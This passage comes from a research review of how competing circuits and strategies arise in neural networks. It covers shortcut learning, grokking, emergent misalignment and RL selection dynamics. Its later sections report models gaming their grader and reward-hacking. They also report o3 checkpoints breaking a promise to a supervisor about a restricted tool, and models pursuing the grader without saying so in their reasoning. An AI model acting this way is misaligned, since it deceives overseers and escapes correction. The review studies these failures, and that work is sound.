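The new last layer could only recombine features that the network already computed, so those features must have included the ones needed for the intended rule. In the image networks, however, they may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, rather than from a circuit that lost a competition. A network trained only on ImageNet reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after the same refitting, so the image networks probably got most of their ability to recognise birds from pretraining.

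CelebA gives cleaner evidence because the network was not pretrained. Refitting its last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, so the network had learned useful features for hair colour during the same training that made it rely on gender.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images like those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks had ignored a complex picture below a simple digit. The lower picture was a harder digit, an item of clothing or a photograph of a vehicle. When the simple digit perfectly predicted the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of picture, but a new last layer could classify the harder digits and the clothing well.

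General-purpose features might explain some of this. As a control, the researchers trained networks to recognise only the upper digit, without involving the lower pictures, and then fitted a new last layer for the lower picture. These networks reached 92.5% on the harder digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. With a perfect shortcut, the networks trained on complete images clearly beat this control only on the harder digits, where they reached 99%. When 1% or 5% of the training images were exceptions to the shortcut, they beat it on all three. This fits the account of gradient starvation, since networks keep learning the rule from the exceptions.

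Last-layer retraining partly meets the standard of proof, because it changes the inside of the network and greatly reduces the error on unusual images. But it adjusts the weight on every feature at once, so the improvement could come from strengthening the intended feature, weakening the shortcut or both. It also shows that researchers can restore a leftover circuit, but not that the circuit was already affecting the network's answers.

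The shortcut may also survive the retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing groups but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

A possible reason comes from Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, who traced how a visual cue's influence spreads through an image classifier. They ran the classifier on two versions of a picture, one with the cue and one without. At a chosen layer, they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version, then measured

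share of effect undone = (logit with cue − logit after replacement) / (logit with cue − logit without cue)

If the cue raises a logit from 2 to 6 and the replacement lowers it to 3, the share of the cue's effect removed is (6 − 3)/(6 − 2), or 75%. The replacement undid much of the cue's effect in earlier layers but often stopped working in later ones, because the cue had already influenced other parts of the representation. Wang and Lu conclude that a correction at a fixed late layer can change the final output without removing the network's dependence on the cue. Their experiment directly tests a cue that the classifier already relies on, so it is better evidence about the dominant mechanism than about a leftover one.

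### Recall against the prompt

In language models, the prompt can affect which of two mechanisms wins. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Apple" by recalling the fact, or with "Google" by copying from the prompt.

On 10,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the copied answer a higher score than the true one in 96% of cases. Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, gave the true answer the higher score in about 30% of cases. That figure rose to almost 45% in the tenth of prompts where the true and false answers were most similar in meaning.

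Ortu and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that accounted for about 70% of the opposition to the copied answer. Both heads attended to the false answer in the prompt and lowered its logit. Multiplying this attention by five, which changed two of the model's 33,264 attention values, raised the share of prompts on which the true answer won from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three values in Pythia also brought its share to 50%. Removing the two heads from GPT-2 small reduced its share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

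The removal experiment meets the central part of the standard, because a weaker mechanism caused most of the exceptions in an intact model where copying nearly always won. However, the heads suppress copying rather than retrieve the fact, so the experiment doesn't isolate a recall circuit. It also provides no evidence that recall had lost control during training. Finally, the prompt begins with "Redefine", so the user arguably wants the copied answer, and it is unclear which answer should count as an error.

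Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found that it worked less well in another model. The model must know each fact before it sees the false statement, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. On a corrected set of 6,098 prompts, strengthening the two heads raised the share of true answers from 4.98% to 46.15%, close to the original result. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, similar changes raised it only from 15% to 22%. Either Llama uses more heads for this task, or the method failed to find the important ones.

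The effect of changing the heads also depended on the topic. After the change, true answers outnumbered copied ones for vehicles, electronics, and internet and telecoms, but the model still usually copied on every other topic. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Honda Aviator".

Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues ended the prompt with a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), the unmodified GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 2,158 of 4,329 prompts and the copied answer to the other 2,171. When they also strengthened the two heads, copied answers fell to 175, but true answers rose only to 2,751, and the model gave some other answer to about 1,400 prompts. This supports the view that the heads mainly suppress copying, since a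 stronger recall mechanism should have turned more of the copied answers into true ones.

### Two goals in a maze

A maze-solving agent gives a clearer example of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Its network has 3.5 million weights and chooses moves from an image of the maze. The agent was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to that corner both earned the reward.

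Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside the corner and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The position of the cheese affected which goal prevailed, as the agent was more likely to reach cheese that was near the point of separation. The straight-line distance from the cheese to that point helped predict the choice even after controlling for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to an efficient agent.

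To look for the mechanism, Mini and colleagues examined a layer with 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of values. In 11 channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's preferred move at the point of separation changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the preferred move changed in only 11%. In a separate test over all squares of 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels also changed the agent's move probabilities more than replacing 11 random channels did.

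Setting a single value to a high number was often enough to draw the agent towards the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this by the average probability of each correct step along the route to a target square, which was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked even better, so the network must also track it in other ways.

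The researchers also tried to weaken each goal separately. They recorded the layer's values with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference while the agent was moving. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. They made a similar adjustment for the corner by comparing mazes in which the agent could and could not reach the extreme top right. Adding it made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. Adding the corner adjustment while subtracting the cheese adjustment produced both effects, so the two goals are at least partly separable.

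The cheese experiments come closest to the standard of proof. They changed specific parts of one network, included controls, and altered how often the agent took the wrong route in mazes unlike those in training. But subtracting the cheese adjustment often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may have removed information about the cheese's location while leaving the cheese-seeking circuit intact.

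The evidence about the corner is weaker. If the pull towards the corner causes the agent's errors, reducing that pull should make the agent go to the cheese more often. The one attempt to reduce it failed, perhaps because the adjustment captured only part of the mechanism. These experiments also used a fully trained network, so they don't show whether either goal controlled the agent's behaviour earlier in training.

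### Goals from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. They then trained 96 of the 108 agents in their main analysis a second time, rewarding a chosen object that in most cases differed from the first. After training, they placed two objects in each maze, using 276 pairs, and recorded which one the agent reached first.

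The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although training had never required them to choose between two objects. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Agents still preferred features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal did not have those features. When the two goals shared a feature, agents developed a much weaker preference for the second goal's new feature than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with gradient starvation.

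An earlier goal can therefore affect an agent's choices after training has switched to a new one. A leftover circuit would have this effect, but a single mechanism that assigns a value to each shape and colour could have it too. Brown and Young's main evidence is behavioural, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by identifying the parts of the network that controlled an agent after the first stage, disabling those parts after the second, and checking whether the agent loses its old preference but can still reach its new goal.

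## What competes when large language models are trained?

Developers train a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Experiments on small networks mostly use one task and repeat the same few thousand examples many times. None of these stages works quite like that, so a result from a small network may apply to one stage and not to another.

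### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, using ten checkpoints spaced evenly through its pretraining. They counted a passage of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had fallen below a small threshold and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by briefly training each checkpoint to follow instructions, then testing it on mathematics, programming, common-sense questions and specialist questions.

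Benchmark scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a lot of text. Mathematics and programming required many more memorised passages than the other two subjects. The researchers then grouped passages by when the model memorised them, grouped test questions by when it began to answer them reliably, and paired groups with similar content. In four pairs from mathematics, accuracy rose sharply after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages that the model memorised later. The researchers call this local grokking because it happens at different times for different parts of the data.

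The grouping makes these curves less striking than they look. Sorting questions by when the answers become reliable guarantees a sharp rise in each group, and the definition of memorisation guarantees a plateau in the loss. The delay between the two isn't guaranteed, but it can be measured only roughly with ten checkpoints. In modular addition, the training and held-out questions are of the same kind, whereas here predicting a passage about algebra and solving an algebra problem are different tasks. The second may come later just because it is harder.

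OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each input through only a few of them. The sequence of experts that an input passes through is its route. For example, a route through experts 3, 17, 5 and 40 in successive layers differs in one place from a route through experts 3, 17, 9 and 40. Li, Fan and Zhou found that the routes of different passages became more alike after the loss on those passages had levelled off, and that the selection of experts for each passage became more consistent from layer to layer.

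This resembles the hidden progress in small networks, where useful structure grew while the loss stayed flat. The researchers interpret it as a move from separate computations for each input towards shared ones. But they did not isolate a memorising circuit or show that one stopped determining the output, so their evidence for delayed generalisation is stronger than their evidence for circuit competition.

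### What changes when data appear only once

Pretraining usually goes through most of its data about once, which changes what "memorised" means. Li, Fan and Zhou note that the loss on a passage can be low before the model has trained on it, because the passage resembles text the model has already seen. Low loss of this kind counts as generalisation by the usual standard.

Training on each example only once also removes much of the advantage of a memorising circuit. In a grokking experiment, the model sees every training pair thousands of times, so a stored answer keeps lowering the training loss. If each example appears only once, every new batch is effectively held-out data, and answers stored from earlier batches don't help. Weight decay also erodes what the model has stored. With typical values of 0.0004 for the learning rate and 0.1 for weight decay, the decay multiplies the weights by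 0.99996 at each step. Weights that the gradient no longer reinforces shrink to 37% of their size after 25,000 steps and to 2% after 100,000.

Memorising still helps when text repeats. Web pages contain duplicated passages, and a fact such as the capital of France recurs in many documents. Pretraining is closer to Farné and colleagues' rules-and-facts task than to a table of sums, because the model needs to keep both rules and facts. It also resembles Huang and colleagues' progression regime, in which the training set is too large to memorise.

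A shortcut doesn't depend on repeated examples, because it also gives the right answer on most new ones. The results on shortcuts should therefore apply to pretraining better than the results on circuits that memorise.

### Larger networks that kept memorising

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found that the smallest of four networks generalised and the three larger ones did not, whereas in grokking experiments larger networks often need fewer examples to generalise. They trained transformers on addition and subtraction of single digits, which gives 200 expressions, and held out four: 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest network, with about 1,460 weights, answered all four correctly in each of ten attempts. Networks with about 5,300, 20,000 and 10.6 million weights answered every expression from the training data correctly but got none of the 40 held-out attempts right.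 On a separate task, reciting 50 capital cities, the three larger networks scored 100% and the smallest 8.2%.

Barron and White conclude that small networks have to find structure because they can't store everything, while larger ones end up memorising. They trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps to see whether it would grok, and it did not.

That long run was a weak test of grokking. It used a learning rate of 0.000001 and a weight decay of 0.1, so weight decay could shrink a weight by at most 14% over the whole run. Under the efficiency theory, a generalising circuit could hardly have overtaken a memorising one in that time. This explains the failure of the two middle-sized networks less well, because they also failed in runs with weight decay and a much higher learning rate.

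The size of the task may explain all the failures. The efficiency theory predicts that memorising wins when the dataset is below a critical size, and a table of 200 expressions may be too small to reach that size, however much of it a network is trained on. If so, any network large enough to memorise the table should do so, and more training would not help.

The smallest network had not learned a general method either. On expressions with numbers up to 19 and at least one two-digit number, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. When the researchers trained networks on arithmetic and capital cities together, no network of any size solved the held-out expressions. Even the largest network was about 650 times smaller than OLMoE. The results are a warning that extra capacity doesn't always lead to generalisation, but four held-out expressions are too few to establish a tradeoff for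 language models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may give malicious answers to non-medical questions. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) investigates why such a model doesn't learn only to give bad medical advice.

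Two solutions fit the fine-tuning data. In the narrow solution, the model gives harmful answers about medicine and behaves normally otherwise. In the general solution, it becomes harmful across many topics. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution, which is the unwanted one here. To obtain the narrow solution, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's responses on other topics:

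total loss = loss on bad medical advice + β × KL divergence on other topics

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original model's, and β sets the penalty's strength. With this penalty, the models gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. The narrow solution was therefore available, but fine-tuning without the penalty did not produce it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions and found the general one more efficient and more stable. When they rescaled the changes from fine-tuning so that both solutions had the same norm, the general solution achieved a lower loss on the medical data. Its loss also rose more slowly than the narrow solution's when they added random noise to the changes.

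The first comparison is close to circuit efficiency, since it measures how well each solution performs for a given norm. But the norm covers only the change made by fine-tuning. The original model presumably learned what harmful advice looks like in general from its pretraining text, so fine-tuning may only need to strengthen what is already there. The narrow solution also has to restrict the change to medical questions, which plausibly adds to its norm. On this view, a solution can be efficient in fine-tuning because pretraining has already built most of it, whereas in modular addition training has to build each circuit from random weights.

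The stability test resembles Carroll and colleagues' measure of complexity, by which the general solution is the simpler one.

The comparison provides limited evidence about competition for two reasons. The researchers obtained the narrow solution by training on two objectives at once, so we should expect it to do somewhat worse on the first objective alone. They also compared finished solutions from separate runs. To see one circuit overtake another, as in grokking, they would need to follow both within one model.

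Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and fairness. Training on health questions alone improved alignment on other topics. Broad solutions therefore seem to have an advantage whether or not developers want them.

### How reinforcement learning selects behaviours

In reinforcement learning, a behaviour can spread only if the model already produces it sometimes. GRPO, a common method, has the model answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this to predict how common a behaviour will become.

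Suppose that a behaviour appears in a share π of the responses and scores g standard deviations higher than the alternatives. Responses with the behaviour are then (1 − π)g above the group average, and the others are πg below it. Each response changes the model in proportion to its score, so the total push towards the behaviour is π(1 − π)g, and the total push away from the alternatives is the same. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = ln(π/(1 − π)), therefore change at the rate

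dL/dt ≈ 2κηg × π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Equations of this type, called replicator equations, come from population biology. The researchers fitted the constant to one run. They found that a behaviour's starting frequency gave some indication of what would happen, but that combining it with the behaviour's advantage predicted the changes more accurately.

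Solving the equation gives the time a behaviour needs to reach half of all responses, in units of 1/(2κη):

| Starting share | Advantage g | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 133 |
| 1% | 1 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,013 |

A behaviour that starts at 1% needs roughly ten times the advantage to keep up with one that starts at 10%. An early lead widens, as it does for the frequencies in modular addition, so the behaviour with the highest reward may not win.

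A behaviour can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response, and w the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. Then

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w × Δs]

The first term is the covariance between w and s, which is positive if responses with more of the trait become more likely. In the second term, Δs is the change in the trait score of the same response, and E is the average over the model's responses.

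For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it mentions the grader in 40% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, which is 30% of all answers. If training raises the share of correct answers to 60%, mentions of the grader rise to 32%, even though the score never depended on them. The covariance is 0.02, and the second term is zero because the text of each answer stays the same.

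The second term matters for traits inside the network. Researchers may measure such a trait by its direction in the network's activations, and training can rotate that direction. The measured trait may then change only because the measurement is out of date. These equations are therefore easiest to apply to behaviours, but different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

### Models that side with their grader

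Reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts accordingly, could spread in this way. It differs from reward-hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of reward-seeking without reward-hacking. A model could write code that passes only the known tests, but it solves the problem properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice the shortcut.

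As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and one that follows their intentions give the same responses. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

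grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

Using two copies matters because documents about comprehensions might make a model write more of them for other reasons. A positive gap means the model follows the grader rather than the users.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that trained capabilities without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during the run. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The growth was therefore specific to the grader, though its strength varied between tests.

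They also tested honesty by making the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards task completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the usual rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

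The method also gave sensible results on models whose behavior the researchers already knew. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to reward-hack, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned reward-hacking less thoroughly showed a much smaller change. Three further models, each trained to please a different authority, sided with that authority on a test of short Python tasks.

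The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training could explain this, but the replication doesn't show which differences matter.

### Why more training may not remove reward-seeking

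Developers can usually weaken a shortcut by adding training examples where it fails. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants also scores well on the new examples.

The exceptions may even favour the wrong mechanism. Suppose that a grader rewards the intended response in 95% of cases and a different one in the other 5%. A model that predicts the grader perfectly earns the reward every time, while a model that follows the developers' intentions misses it 5% of the time. The grader's mistakes therefore act as exceptions to the intended rule. Correcting them would remove the grader-predicting model's advantage, but both models would then score equally well, so the reward would still not favour the intended one.

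Penalising signs of reward-seeking can also fail. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 run reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so some of these actions came without open reasoning about the grader.

Suppose training penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned the grader. The model might stop trying to satisfy the grader, or it might keep trying without mentioning it, and its written reasoning would look the same either way. As in the small networks of Samanta and colleagues, training against an output can suppress it without removing the mechanism that produces it.

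### Varied training and general strategies

A strategy that works in many environments gets more practice than one that works in only one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

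The replicator equation can illustrate the argument. Suppose that N environments share the training equally. A local strategy works in only one of them, so it receives only 1/N of the training, while a general strategy benefits from all of it. Let each local strategy start at 10% of the responses in its own environment, and let all strategies have the same advantage in reward. The general strategy then reaches half of the responses first if there are enough environments:

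| Starting share of general strategy | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9 |
| 0.1% | 77 |
| 0.01% | 755 |

If the general strategy starts out ten times rarer, about ten times as many environments are needed, which gives a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight boundary from its own toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

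Shared pathways have the same advantage in the networks of Saxe and colleagues. Once the general strategy earns most of the reward, little is also left for the local ones to gain, much as in gradient starvation. The calculation assumes that practice in one environment helps the general strategy equally in all the others. If a model learns to predict graders separately for each kind of task, a variety of tasks doesn't give that strategy this advantage.

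The o3 results fit the prediction, because reward-seeking tended to grow as training continued, but they are not a direct test, because the researchers compared checkpoints from one run. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same number of steps on different numbers of environments.

### One strategy or several

If selection favours general strategies, a model might learn one strategy and apply it consistently, or it might keep several and switch between them, which could make its behaviour erratic. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that the outcome depends on how easily a model can distinguish its training environments and how strongly training encourages shared circuits. Mixed training could produce a generalist, a model with a different policy for each kind of environment, or a model whose strategies keep displacing each other.

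Hägele and colleagues offer a way to measure consistency in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total error. Suppose two models each give wrong answers 20% of the time, with a wrong answer counted as 1 and a right one as 0. The first always fails on the same fifth of the questions, so its variance is zero and its error-incoherence is 0%. The second has a 20% chance of failing on each question. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 80%.

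Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent when models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in some experiments but not all. In an artificial task, variance accounted for nearly all the error as models grew. This supports the view that failures of capable models may look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If scaling up a model reduced its squared bias from 0.10 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.05 to 0.03, error-incoherence would rise from 33% to 75%, although the larger model would be more consistent and more accurate.

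A language model's answers can vary even without competing circuits, because the model usually chooses each token at random according to its probability. If a single circuit gives one of two answers a logit lead of 0.4, the model chooses that answer about 60% of the time. The probability is the same if one circuit adds 4 to the lead and another subtracts 3.6. Two opposing circuits can also produce consistent answers when one is much stronger. Repeating the question therefore can't show whether circuits are competing, but removing one of them could.

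A single strategy can also look erratic if the beliefs it depends on vary. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeking model can be wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. In their honesty test, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 48% of cases, averaged over the two sets of documents, which looks nearly random. But the difference between the documents accounts for about 61% of the variance in its choices, compared with about 3% for the early checkpoint. On this test, reinforcement learning made the model's choices easier to predict from its beliefs about the grader.

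This supports the idea of one increasingly dominant strategy, but only for this kind of task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular inputs, since a model might think about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training but rely on simple habits of pleasing the user in ordinary conversation. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favours any pattern that leads to behaviour which gets the pattern selected, even one as limited as closing every bracket in a piece of code. Many such patterns can spread together if they rarely conflict.

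A model with a separate policy for each environment would behave consistently within each kind of task and change abruptly between them, so researchers could look for it by asking the same question in different contexts. Even a clear change could come from either two circuits or one circuit that takes the context into account. To tell which, researchers would have to disable the parts that matter in one context and check whether the behaviour in the other persists.
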